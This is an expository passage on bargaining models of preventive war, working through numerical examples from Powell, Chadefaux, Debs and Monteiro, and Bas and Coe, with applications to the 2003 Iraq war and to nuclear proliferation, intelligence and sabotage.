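Weapons programs do not usually follow a timetable that both sides know. Suppose instead that the program succeeds with probability q in each period, and that success increases the rising state's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6 in the next period. If the program does not succeed, it has the same probability of succeeding in the next period.

The declining state can work out whether to wait one more period by comparing two amounts.

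- If it waits and nothing happens, it can keep all of this period's benefits, worth 1, and still fight in the next period, which is worth 0.95 × 12.8 = 12.16 today. The total is 13.16. Fighting now is worth 12.8, so waiting gains 0.36.
- If the program succeeds, the declining state will have 10.4 from peace instead of the 12.8 it could have had from war. That loss of 2.4 is worth 2.28 today.

Waiting is worthwhile for the declining state if 2.28q is at most 0.36, where q is the program's chance of success per period. Peace is therefore possible if q is no higher than about 15.8 percent. If q is 20 percent, the declining state attacks at once.

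A weapons program with a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period takes ten periods on average, and the two states can stay at peace. If both knew that it would take exactly ten periods, they would fight just before it finished. An uncertain date can prevent war because the declining state is never sure that its advantage is about to end. When deciding whether to attack, it weighs the certain damage of war against a small risk of losing power.

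In the previous section's example, an even chance of a shift to 0.6 did not cause a war because there was only one draw, and if it failed, power never shifted. But a program that fails this year can usually try again next year. If it has an even chance of success every year, the declining state should attack, because 50 percent is far above the limit.

Powell also extended his condition to random shifts. War is then certain if the expected change over one period in what one side can guarantee itself exceeds the bargaining surplus. In this example, that happens only when the chance of success is above 68 percent. Between 16 and 68 percent, the condition is not met, but the declining state still attacks because the risk recurs every period.

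One of his examples is Fearon's model of civil war, in which rebels fight when the government is briefly weak because it will probably be strong again in the next period.

Powell thinks the best direct evidence for the mechanism comes from party politics. In a model by Rui de Figueiredo, a party that seldom wins office makes its policies hard to reverse when it does win, even though this makes them less effective. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely when politically weak to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual items of spending. This supports the idea that a party will give something up to lock in a gain it expects to lose, but it does not show how large a risk would lead a government to start a war.

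The limits are much stricter if the rising state makes the demands, because it takes the whole surplus after the shift. The table lists the conditions for peace in each case.

| Change to the shift | Declining state makes the offers | Rising state makes the demands |
|---|---|---|
| A later known date for the jump to 0.6 | No date is late enough | No date is late enough |
| Equal steps to 0.6 | At least 6 periods | At least 17 periods |
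| A smaller jump | To 0.47 or less | To 0.22 or less |
| Random arrival of the jump to 0.6 | At most 16 percent per period | At most 6 percent per period |

As before, the two columns are best read as the ends of a range.

### Postponing the shift again and again

Postponing a program once only delays the war, but a government that can do it once may be able to do it again. Suppose the rising state would finish its weapon in the next period without interference, and its rival can try to prevent this in every period. If each attempt works 90 percent of the time, the weapon has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any period. This is the same problem as a program that succeeds by chance, so peace is possible. If the attempts cost nothing, peace requires each one to have at least an 84 percent chance of working.

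This holds only if the declining state can keep trying and each attempt is as likely to work as the last. If a method of sabotage works only once or twice before the other side learns to stop it, the declining state will eventually run out of methods. Both states then know when the weapon will arrive, and the declining state attacks just before that date.

The outcome also depends on when the declining state discovers that an attempt has failed. If it finds out only after the weapon exists, it is too late for a preventive attack, and the calculation above applies. If it finds out while it can still attack, it knows that the shift will happen in the next period, faces the value of 0.37 again, and goes to war. In that case, with a failure rate of 10 percent, peace would last about ten periods on average before the war.

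The examples also treat the chance of success as fixed, although the rising state may respond to interference by changing how it works. In *Mowing the grass*, Gibilisco (2023) studied a similar problem in counterterrorism, where governments repeatedly attack armed groups to destroy their capacity, with quiet periods while the groups recover. He asked why a group would rebuild if it expected another attack. In his model, the group chooses how much capacity to build, and that capacity carries over between periods. Both sides have reasons to be unpredictable, which is enough to produce cycles of attack and recovery even if neither wants revenge or has private information. The model suggests that repeated attacks need not make the other side give up, but a state close to a nuclear weapon may have more to gain from a single success than an armed group does.

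Attempts to postpone the shift must be more reliable if they also lower the declining state's payoff. Suppose each period's attempt lowers it by c. The state's gain from waiting one more period then falls from 0.36 to 0.36 − c, so the highest chance of failure it can tolerate is (0.36 − c)/2.28. If c = 0.1, this is about 11 percent, so the attempt must work about 89 percent of the time. If c = 0.2, it is about 7 percent, so the attempt must work about 93 percent of the time.

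If a method always prevented the shift in power, the declining state would keep 0.84 in each period, minus the cost of its efforts, compared with 0.64 from war. War would still be the better choice if those efforts cost more than 0.20 per period for ever.

Powell describes the same problem in terms of the cost of deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces needed to deter the Soviet Union. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but feared that paying for it indefinitely would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment.

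In Powell's model of this choice, each state divides its resources between its armed forces and consumption. If the states are very patient, at least one prefers war when f is less than the two states' total spending on their forces plus the loss a state can expect if its rival is the one to rearm and attack. For example, suppose that spending totals 0.13, and a state's chance of winning is 0.1 higher if it rearms and attacks than if its rival does. With f = 0.2, the sum is 0.13 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.21, which is slightly more than f, so at least one state prefers war.

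## When the rising state chooses whether to arm, and can hide it

In the models so far, the rising state's power grows no matter what the state does. Political scientists call such a shift exogenous. But a government has to order and pay for a nuclear program, and can cancel it. The shift in power that follows is endogenous, meaning it results from the state's own decision to invest in arms.

One objection to the argument so far is that a rising state that foresees an attack should limit its own rise. In Powell's game, if the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 0.2 to 0.6, its rival attacks and leaves it with a payoff of 3.2. If it could stop at 0.4, there would be no war and it would get 6.08.

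### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, made this objection into a model. Fearon had mentioned the possibility but had not worked it out formally. Chadefaux starts with two states that divide a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state makes the offers, and a war costs each side a fixed amount c. The declining state fights in the first period if

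p<sub>2</sub> > [(1 + δ)p<sub>1</sub> + (1 − δ)c]/δ.

With δ = 0.95, c = 0.1 and p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.42. If p<sub>2</sub> is 0.6, the states fight, and the war is worth 1.46 to the declining state and 0.29 to the rising state.

He then lets the states bargain over military resources as well as territory. Each offer now covers this period's division of the land and the share of resources each side will hold in the next period, which determines its chance of winning. The rising state can offer to keep only enough resources for a p<sub>2</sub> of 0.4. It gives up all the land in the first period and takes half in the second. The declining state gets 1.475 from this deal and the rising state gets 0.475, so both do better than in a war.

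Chadefaux proved that in this version every equilibrium is peaceful, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. The deal does not depend on a promise about the future, because a state that has scrapped its battleships cannot threaten anyone with them next year.

States sometimes trade in power this way. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The United States agreed to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put the French and German industries most needed for war under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow without alarming France as much.

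These cases show that governments bargain over power, but not that the bargains prevented wars. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without a naval treaty. Chadefaux points to a bias in the other direction, since a state that expects trouble may decide not to build the ships at all, leaving historians no negotiation to record. Both problems make his argument hard to test.

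### Why such a bargain may fail

On this account, war happens under complete information only if bargaining over power is impossible or too costly. Chadefaux gives several reasons why it might be.

Some sources of power, such as an army's training and morale or the knowledge of a country's scientists, are hard to hand over. He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because these count mostly in combination with weapons and territory, which a state can give up. A more serious difficulty is that some capabilities come only in large units. A first nuclear weapon may change the chance of winning so abruptly that the rising state must choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side.

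Other assets are both valuable in themselves and a source of power, such as land, which feeds people and also supports an army. A declining state may demand a lot of land now to slow its decline, while the rising state would benefit from this concession only later, when its growth has restored its position. Fearon found that two equally patient states can still avoid war, but Chadefaux showed that states may fight if the rising one cares less about the future than its rival does. He suggests that China might refuse to slow its economy simply to reassure its neighbours.

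A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others, and what it loses to them may be worth more than peace with the first. Chadefaux models this with three states, two of which never deal with each other, and no alliances. He calls these assumptions unrealistic, but the basic problem does not seem to depend on them.

Domestic politics can also block a deal. In 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed another naval agreement that many in the army and on the right considered treason. Even if a leader can make such a concession, a successor may reverse it.

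All of this assumes that each side can see what the other has. Inspectors can count battleships in a harbour, but a government can hide an enrichment plant in a tunnel.

### Arming that a rival may not see

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built a model around this difficulty. It needs no treaty over arms. The declining state can threaten to attack a program, and the rising state decides whether to risk one. The moves come in this order:

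1. The rising state decides whether to start a weapons program, which costs m. The program has no effect in the current period. In the next, it raises the rising state's chance of winning from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>.
2. If there is a program, the declining state detects it with probability s. If there is none, it finds nothing. Finding nothing therefore does not prove that the rival is not arming.
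3. The declining state either attacks or offers a division of the benefits.
4. The rising state accepts the offer or fights. If there is no war, a program started in step 1 is now complete, and the declining state must make larger offers from then on.

The example below adds these moves to Powell's game, with the usual δ = 0.95, f = 0.2 and rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The program costs 1, the same as one period's benefits, and the rising state has only one chance to start it. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Debs and Monteiro.

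Suppose first that the declining state always detects a program. It would attack any program it found, as it does in Powell's game when it knows the shift is coming. The rising state would then be left with 2.2, having spent 1 on a program it never used, whereas it gets 3.2 if it does not arm. It therefore does not arm, and the declining state has no reason to attack.

Debs and Monteiro found that when arming is fully visible, peace holds no matter how large the potential shift is, because a larger shift makes the rival's threat to attack more believable. If the shift is too small to be worth a war, the rising state arms openly and its rival lets it. This reverses Fearon's result, in which a large shift that neither state chooses can cause war even when both have complete information.

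Now suppose that the declining state may miss the program and attacks only if it has evidence. An undetected program is worth an extra 6.08 to the rising state, before subtracting its cost of 1. If s is the chance of detection, the rising state gains from arming when (1 − s) × 6.08 is greater than 1, or when s is below about 84 percent.

If the chance of detection were 50 percent, the rising state would arm. But its rival, anticipating this, would attack even without evidence of a program. If the rising state expected an attack whether or not it armed, it would not waste money on a program. If it never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack. No pair of fixed plans is stable, so in equilibrium each side has to be unpredictable.

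How much suspicion justifies an attack depends on the cost of each possible mistake.

- If the rising state is not arming, peace is worth 16.8 to the declining state and war 12.8, so a mistaken attack costs it 4.
- If the rising state is secretly arming, peace is worth 10.72, so failing to attack costs it 2.08.

The declining state should therefore attack without evidence only if it thinks its rival is more than about 66 percent likely to be arming (4 divided by 6.08). In equilibrium, the rising state arms 79 percent of the time. When the declining state looks for evidence and finds none, its estimate of that likelihood falls from 79 percent to the 66 percent threshold, and it attacks 67 percent of the time. War breaks out in 80 percent of cases, and about one war in six is against a state that was not arming.

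The percentages are better read as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, since no government decides on war by lottery. They are this high because the program is cheap and detection is poor. If the program cost slightly more than three periods' worth of benefits, the rising state would not risk it even with a 50 percent chance of detection.

Better detection reduces mistaken wars sooner than it reduces the overall risk of war. If the chance of detection is 80 percent, only about 2 percent of wars are against a state that is not arming, compared with 34 percent if there is no detection. But the total chance of war is still 77 percent, because the rising state almost always arms and usually gets caught. Once the chance of detection passes 84 percent, the rising state no longer gains from arming, and the risk of war disappears.

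### Why cheaper wars are more often mistaken

Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. It is therefore only partly true that a state able to win such a war easily has less need to fight one because its threat would deter any rival from arming.

The table shows this in the example as war becomes less destructive, with everything else unchanged and a detection chance of 50 percent.

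| Share of benefits that war destroys (f) | Suspicion needed to attack without evidence | Chance that the rising state arms | Chance of attack without evidence | Total chance of war | Share of wars against a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 66% | 79% | 67% | 80% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 29% | 45% | 71% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 24% | 72% | 76% | 72% |

When war costs less, the declining state needs less suspicion to justify an attack. The rising state arms less often because its rival is so ready to fight. The declining state's rival is then probably not arming, but the declining state cannot confirm this, and a small remaining risk is enough to make it attack. When f is 0.05, nearly three-quarters of the wars are mistaken attacks on a state that was not arming, even though both sides judge the odds correctly.

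Debs and Monteiro also conclude that war becomes more likely as the shift in power grows relative to the losses from preventive war. In the example, this is true only up to a point. If war destroys more than about 27 percent of the benefits, the declining state will not attack even if it discovers a program, so the rising state arms without a war. Below that level, war becomes possible. Reducing the losses further hardly changes the total risk of war, but it does change which states are attacked.

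Giving the rising state a single chance to arm is an important simplification. A real state that holds back this year may try to arm next year, which makes an attack that would end the danger for good more attractive. Programs also advance in stages, and a rival may detect one stage but miss another.

### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, which it suspected of developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It became clear only afterwards that Iraq had no such weapons and no consistent programs to make them. Many scholars have attributed the war to bias or self-deception on one or both sides. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a debate on the political science blog *The Duck of Minerva*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argued that rational governments could have fought the same war.

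Debs and Monteiro argue that Washington's main aim in invading Iraq in 2003 was to prevent a large and rapid shift in power. A nuclear-armed Saddam would have been safe from any outside attempt to remove him. The 1991 war suggested that defeating Iraq would be fairly cheap, and they write that officials expected an invasion to cost far less than deterring or deposing Saddam once he had a bomb.

On this account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing of the war. The US government lost confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time and began to worry, on flimsy evidence, that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat even a one percent chance of that happening as a certainty. In the model's terms, s had fallen and the harm from an undetected program had grown.

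The example shows that a very low threshold for attack can be rational. If war destroys only 1 percent of the benefits, the declining state should attack without evidence once its suspicion passes about 3 percent. This conclusion holds only if the war destroys as little as the government expects.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, after nearly four years away. Their findings were ambiguous and did not give Washington the incontrovertible proof it wanted that Iraq had disarmed.

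Unlike Iraq, North Korea had a nuclear program and went on to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro give two reasons why the United States invaded Iraq instead. First, a preventive war against North Korea would have been much more destructive, because North Korea could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons alone. Second, a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea. The model therefore predicts an invasion of Iraq rather than North Korea, even though only North Korea was arming.

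The comparison supports the model only loosely. Debs and Monteiro claim only that their theory shows why war with Iraq became more likely after 2001, not that it would have predicted this particular war. They also accept that a rationalist theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. Much of their explanation of the timing therefore depends on a change in the administration's beliefs that the model takes as given.

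### Lake's objections

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), David Lake had used the same war to argue that bargaining theory was not enough. He agreed that Iraq's inability to commit itself credibly mattered, but he thought the problem was insoluble for reasons the theory leaves out: the Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send a clear signal to several audiences at once. Lake also argued that both governments had deluded themselves, rather than simply lacking information. He called for a new behavioural theory of war.

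He did not give up on bargaining as the framework. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe a paradigm shift in the theory of war, from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining.

Lake disagreed with Debs and Monteiro partly about what American officials believed. As they quote him, he held that everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If so, officials had a false belief rather than the uncertainty that their model depends on. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt in time.

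This disagreement matters because the model assumes that the declining state's suspicion is correct on average. When that state estimates a 14 percent chance of a program, a program exists in 14 percent of such cases. Lake argues that Washington got the odds wrong and was itself to blame. The invasion alone cannot show whether Lake is right, because a biased government and an unbiased one willing to attack on a low probability could both have attacked a country without weapons.

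Debs and Monteiro accept that misperception was part of what happened, and say that the Bush administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of evidence that Iraq had no weapons. But they argue that misperception was not necessary for the war and so was not really a cause of it. This goes too far, because even if rational leaders might have started the war, these leaders may not have started it for rational reasons. Debs and Monteiro's better argument is that the war had broad support, and that people still disagree about whether Al Gore would have invaded as president. If he might have, the administration's particular biases cannot be the whole explanation.

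Saddam's behaviour is harder for the model to explain. He refused to acknowledge that he had dismantled his nuclear program, despite Washington's repeated requests. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his enemies at home unsure. This looks like Chadefaux's problem of third parties, since admitting weakness to one opponent would also have revealed it to the others. Debs and Monteiro object that Saddam had faced the same audiences for more than a decade before 2003, so the audiences cannot explain why the war came when it did. This answers the question of timing but not why he kept up the ambiguity when an invasion was close. They suggest he hoped that Russia or France would block the war, or that casualties would turn the American public against it, which was risky but not irrational.

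In the example, a state that is not arming gets 3.2 whether or not the declining state attacks, because the declining state never offers it more than it could get by fighting. It would therefore give up nothing to prove that it is not arming. The example does not fit Saddam's case, because he had far more to lose from an invasion and so should have been willing to give up a good deal for such proof.

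The most serious objection may be Lake's point that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a country after defeating it, which was very high in Iraq. In the example, a government that expects war to destroy 5 percent of the benefits needs only a 14 percent suspicion to attack. If war would really destroy 30 percent, it should not attack even with proof. Debs and Monteiro can explain why leaders who expected war to destroy little would fight, but not why they expected that.

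A commentary in Washington Monthly adds that the United States planned from the start to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy, which the theory does not explain. Uncertainty about weapons may explain the plan to occupy, because a government that does not know whether a program exists also does not know which buildings to bomb, but it does not explain the plan to build a democracy.

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, objected from within the rationalist approach that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. If he is right, Washington had less reason to be uncertain when it invaded than it had before.

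## When a weapons program advances by chance and is watched imperfectly

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the declining state does not know whether its rival is arming. In practice, governments often know that a program exists and are unsure only how far along it is. American leaders knew well before the first Soviet test in 1949 that the Soviet Union was trying to copy the bomb, but they expected the work to take much longer.

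The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have built two models of this problem. In the simpler one, from *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), two states bargain in every period, and each has some chance of acquiring a new military technology before the next. Neither can change that chance except by going to war. They act on the shift in power they expect, so they may fight to prevent one that would never have come, or fail to prevent one that comes early. War is more likely when a shift is probable and would be large and lasting.

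In Fearon's model, a declining state fights to avoid a worse peace later. Bas and Coe found that a state can also fight now because it fears a later war. Power always shifts towards the same state in the earlier models, but in theirs either state may get the technology first and the other may then catch up. One of their examples is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Māori tribes that had recently acquired muskets from European traders attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe interpret these attacks as attempts to stop rivals from getting muskets too.

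Bas and Coe also ask why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, even though in June 1946 he wrote himself a note about dropping one on Stalin. Other accounts stress that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral doubts. Bas and Coe think part of the reason was the belief that a Soviet bomb was still many years away.

### A program in two stages

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe let the rising state decide whether to pursue the weapon, and they divide the program into two stages. The first might be learning to enrich uranium, and the second building a working device. Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) sets out an earlier version of the model. Each period has the following steps.

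1. The declining state may receive intelligence. With probability σ it learns which stage the program has reached. Otherwise it learns nothing.
2. It attacks, or it offers a division of the benefits, which the rising state accepts or rejects. Rejection means war.
3. If there is peace, the rising state decides whether to work on the program. In the first stage, its work succeeds with probability ε. In the second stage, it succeeds with probability λ and produces a weapon. A state that completes the first stage also has a chance λ of completing the second in the same period.
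4. If the rising state has built a weapon, everyone knows it, for instance because of a test. The declining state must make larger offers from then on.

Progress depends on luck because engineers work partly by trial and error. Neither government can know when the next success will come.

Without an agreement, the rising state always works on its program, because the declining state would treat it no better if it stopped and a finished weapon would bring it larger concessions. The program costs nothing in this model, unlike in Debs and Monteiro's. In separate work, Bas and Coe examine when a deal could stop the program.

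We can add these stages to Powell's game, again with δ = 0.95, f = 0.2 and the rising state's chance of winning increasing from 0.2 to 0.6. We set ε to 30 percent and λ to 20 percent. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bas and Coe.

If the declining state knows that the program has reached the second stage, it attacks at once. At that stage the weapon has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each period, and the declining state can tolerate at most about 15.8 percent in this game, as worked out earlier.

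If the declining state knows the program is still in the first stage, the chance of a weapon by the next period is only 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. That is well below the limit, so it waits. It can also keep all the benefits until the weapon arrives, because the rising state would rather get nothing for now and continue its program than fight while weak.

### How suspicion grows without news

The declining state usually has to estimate which stage the program has reached. Of 100 programs that were all in the first stage one period ago, on average 70 are still there, 24 have reached the second stage and 6 have produced a weapon. If the declining state has seen no weapon, its rival's program must be among the other 94, so the chance that it is in the second stage is 24/94, or about 26 percent.

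After another period without news, the same calculation gives 49 programs in the first stage and 36 in the second, so the chance is 36/85, or about 42 percent. The table continues the example.

| Periods since the program was last known to be in the first stage | Chance that it is now in the second stage | Chance of a weapon by the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 42% | 11.9% |
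| 3 | 54% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 63% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 70% | 15.7% |
| 6 | 75% | 16.5% |

The declining state learns nothing from a missing report itself, because its agencies are equally likely to fail in either stage. It grows more suspicious because the rising state has had more time to make progress. The absence of a weapon is evidence against this suspicion, but in this example it is too weak to stop the suspicion from growing.

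If the declining state has a 10 percent chance of learning the program's stage in each period, it attacks after six periods without news, when the chance of a weapon by the next period exceeds 15.8 percent. The hope of reassuring intelligence gives it some reason to wait longer, but not enough to delay the attack. If it learns before then that the program is still in the first stage, its suspicion falls to zero and the count starts again.

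Suspicion can level off short of certainty. When the second stage is easier than the first, a program that has reached it usually produces a weapon soon, so a long period without a weapon suggests that the program may still be in the first stage. With ε at 20 percent and λ at 30 percent, the estimated probability that the program has reached the second stage never rises above 58 percent. A declining state may therefore never be suspicious enough to attack without firm intelligence.

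### Surprise weapons, crises and mistaken wars

The same two states, with the same aims and abilities, can end up in very different situations. In the example with a 10 percent chance of intelligence, the rising state gets its weapon 50 percent of the time. In 20 percent of cases, the declining state discovers that the program is in the second stage and attacks. In the other 30 percent, it attacks after six periods without news. About a quarter of the attacks made without news hit a program that was still in the first stage.

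Bas and Coe call a preventive attack a mistaken war when the declining state acts reasonably on what it knows but could have safely waited. The state is wrong only about the program's progress, since the rising state in this model is always trying to build a weapon. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a different kind of mistake, because Iraq had no such program.

A weapon can also come as a surprise if the rising state completes both stages quickly. Coe thinks the Soviet program of 1945 to 1949 fits this pattern. Between these outcomes, there may be crises in which suspicion grows and war seems close, but new intelligence then shows that the program has made little progress. His example is Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that the programs were rudimentary. Bas and Coe also argue that fear of an Israeli bomb contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967,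 though they call the historical work behind this view controversial.

Similar disputes can therefore end differently even when the governments' resolve and the cost of war are the same. The model is hard to test on single cases because a surprise weapon, a crisis and a war are all consistent with it. Bas and Coe's more testable prediction is that attacks should cluster when a potential attacker thinks the program is close to success.

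### Do states attack when success seems near?

To test this, Bas and Coe combined a list of attacks and serious plans to attack nuclear programs with American intelligence estimates of when those programs would succeed. They counted a program as nearing success if the most likely range began four years away or less, so an estimate of four to eight years would count.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarises results for 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of the cases in which the weapons program seemed near success and in 1.9 percent of the others. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the program seemed near success.

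These rates are based on very few attacks, at least four and at most about thirteen among the 219 cases, depending on how many cases were near and how many distant. Reclassifying one or two attacks could remove much of the difference between the two groups. The 219 cases are also probably single years of a smaller number of programs, and years from the same program are not independent evidence. Another of Bas and Coe's tests covers only 22 episodes, which is why the cases are probably single years.

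As Bas and Coe classified them, the two best-known preventive strikes do not support the prediction. They assumed that nobody thought Iraq or Syria was close to success before Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007, because neither country had finished a suitable reactor. Both strikes would therefore count as attacks on distant programs. Coe's earlier account used both as examples of attacks on programs that had reached their second stage. The disagreement is about where the dangerous stage begins. Israeli leaders may have considered a nearly finished reactor their last good chance to attack, even if a bomb was still years away.

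Bas and Coe had estimates only from the United States, so for other potential attackers, such as Israel, they mostly had to assume that American estimates were a good guide. They also had to judge which attacks were preventive. For instance, they left out the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because the strikes were meant to punish Iraq and the nuclear sites they hit were inactive.

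In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe conclude that a program's progress and the intelligence about it explain how most of these interactions went. The finding on when governments seriously considered attacking supports this better than the finding on when they attacked, because there are more cases of the former. But officials already thinking about an attack may ask for more intelligence and read it more pessimistically, so the intelligence estimate may not always be what led them to consider attacking.

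The model also produces far more wars than have occurred. In the simulations Coe plots, the chance that the dispute ends in war is mostly above 85 percent. Those simulations cover a state that would attack if it knew the program was in its second stage. Many real governments may not meet that condition, because they expect a war to be worse than living with the weapon.

### What happens when intelligence, attacks or defences improve

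A policy affects the program directly and also changes how long the declining state is willing to wait. These effects often work against each other. The table shows the chance of each eventual outcome of the dispute as we change one feature of the example at a time. The chance of war includes mistaken wars.

| Change to the example | Periods without news before an attack | Chance of a weapon | Chance of war | Chance of a mistaken war |
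|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| Chance of intelligence is 30%, not 10% | 7 | 43% | 57% | 1% |
| War destroys 15% of benefits, not 20% | 1 | 6% | 94% | 68% |
| Weapon raises the chance of winning to 0.55, not 0.6 | No attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage succeeds 20% of the time, not 30% | 18 | 70% | 30% | Under 1% |
| Second stage succeeds 18% of the time, not 20% | 9 | 59% | 41% | 2% |
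| Second stage succeeds 15% of the time, not 20% | No attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bas and Coe found that better intelligence usually increases the total chance of war, even though it nearly eliminates mistaken wars, because the declining state more often catches the program in its second stage.

The opposite can happen when intelligence is poor and the declining state is quick to attack. If λ is 40 percent, the declining state attacks after a single period without news. Raising the chance of intelligence from 10 to 50 percent then increases the chance of a weapon from 13 to 18 percent and makes war less likely. Most of the intelligence shows that the program is still in its first stage. After each such report, the declining state waits again, which gives the program another chance to succeed.

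Making war less damaging has a clearer effect. The declining state has less reason to wait, so it attacks sooner, prevents more weapons and makes more mistakes. In the example, reducing the damage from 20 to 15 percent of the benefits makes it attack after one period without news. More than two-thirds of all disputes then end in a mistaken war.

Chicago Policy Review adds that a better ability to strike may deter a state from starting a program at all. In the version without agreements, this cannot happen because the program is free and the rising state gains nothing by giving it up. Debs and Monteiro's model is better suited to that question.

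The effect of a new military capability also depends on whether it works before or after the rival has a weapon. Missile defences reduce what the weapon can achieve, so the declining state has less to lose by waiting. Coe concludes that such defences, and better ways of striking a state that already has nuclear weapons, may make proliferation more likely and war less likely. In the example, if the weapon raises the rising state's chance of winning to only 0.55, the declining state does not attack even when it knows that the program is in its second stage, so the rising state is certain to get its weapon eventually.

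### Delay early and late in a program

Sabotage that slows the first stage can make the weapon more likely. In the table, lowering the chance of completing this stage from 30 to 20 percent raises the chance of a weapon from 50 to 70 percent. If the declining state still attacked after six periods without news, the same sabotage would lower the chance of a weapon to 42 percent. But because suspicion now grows more slowly, the declining state waits up to 18 periods, and the extra time more than makes up for the slower work.

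Bas and Coe found the same reversal for most large changes in the speed of a program. A delay too small to change how long the declining state waits before attacking makes a weapon less likely, as intended, but war more likely. A larger delay usually makes a weapon more likely and war less likely. Similarly, foreign help or better scientists may make a state less likely to get the weapon, because its rival attacks sooner.

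In the example, slowing the first stage makes a weapon more likely but still raises the declining state's expected payoff, from 13.3 to 13.7. War is less likely, and the weapon, if it comes, tends to come later. A government that cares only about preventing proliferation would judge the sabotage a failure, but one that also counts the cost of war would not.

Slowing the second stage is riskier if the change is small, because the program then spends longer in the stage where discovery leads to an attack. If the declining state already knows that the program has reached this stage, sabotage that lowers the program's chance of success from 20 to 18 percent per period does not prevent war, because 18 percent is still above the limit of 15.8 percent. Lowering the chance to 15 percent would prevent war, but only because the declining state would then prefer to wait and accept a weapon when it comes.

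Bas and Coe also found an exception to the usual effect of a large delay in the second stage. When both stages are hard, and about equally so, slowing the second may make the declining state attack sooner, because a program that has not produced a weapon is then more likely to be in the second stage already.

A setback that returns the program to its first stage does more to prevent an immediate war. It lowers the chance of a weapon by the next period from 20 to 6 percent, so the declining state can wait again. Bas and Coe treat Iraq's program as starting over after the Israeli strike of 1981, and Iran's after Iraq's last successful strike on the Bushehr reactor in 1988. Their model does not include a limited strike as a separate option, but the same calculation shows the effect such a setback would have.

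The declining state must also know that the setback worked. It will wait six periods without further news if it is sure that the program is back in its first stage, but only three if it thinks the chance of this is even. Inspectors have lacked access to Iran's bombed sites since 2025, which creates this kind of doubt regardless of what the strikes destroyed.

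## Sabotage, sanctions and limited strikes as delaying tactics

In Bas and Coe's model, the declining state can only wait or go to war. Real governments can also use sabotage, sanctions and limited strikes, which delay a rival's weapons capability without ending its ability to pursue it. These tactics can prevent a war by shrinking the coming power shift. They can also make war more likely, because the rival may respond by arming more heavily or moving its program out of reach.

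### Limited force in place of war

Peter Schram uses the term "hassling" for limited force that reduces a rival's rise. In *Hassling* (2021), he argued that such operations can prevent war, though academics and policy makers have often regarded them as dangerous because a misstep could lead to one. If a state's rise rules out any peaceful bargain, hassling can weaken it enough to make a bargain possible again, and both states can gain.

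In Powell's game, with δ = 0.95 and f = 0.2 as before, the declining state attacks if the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 0.2 to 0.6. War gives the declining state 12.8 and the rising state 3.2. Suppose instead that the declining state can bomb part of the program, at a loss of 1 to itself, so that the rising state's chance reaches only 0.4. Peace is then worth 13.92 − 1 = 12.92 to the declining state, slightly more than war. The rising state gets 6.08 minus the damage from the bombs, so it also prefers the bombing to a war as long as that damage is below 2.88.

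The reduction has to last. If the target rebuilds and reaches 0.6 one period later, the strike has only split the rise into two steps, and the rise is still too fast for peace.

Limited force can also disrupt a peace that would otherwise have held, if it does little harm to the state using it. If the rising state were going to stop at 0.4 anyway, there would be no war. But bombing that kept it at 0.3 would raise the declining state's payoff from 13.92 to 15.44, so the declining state would want to bomb if its losses from doing so were less than 1.52.

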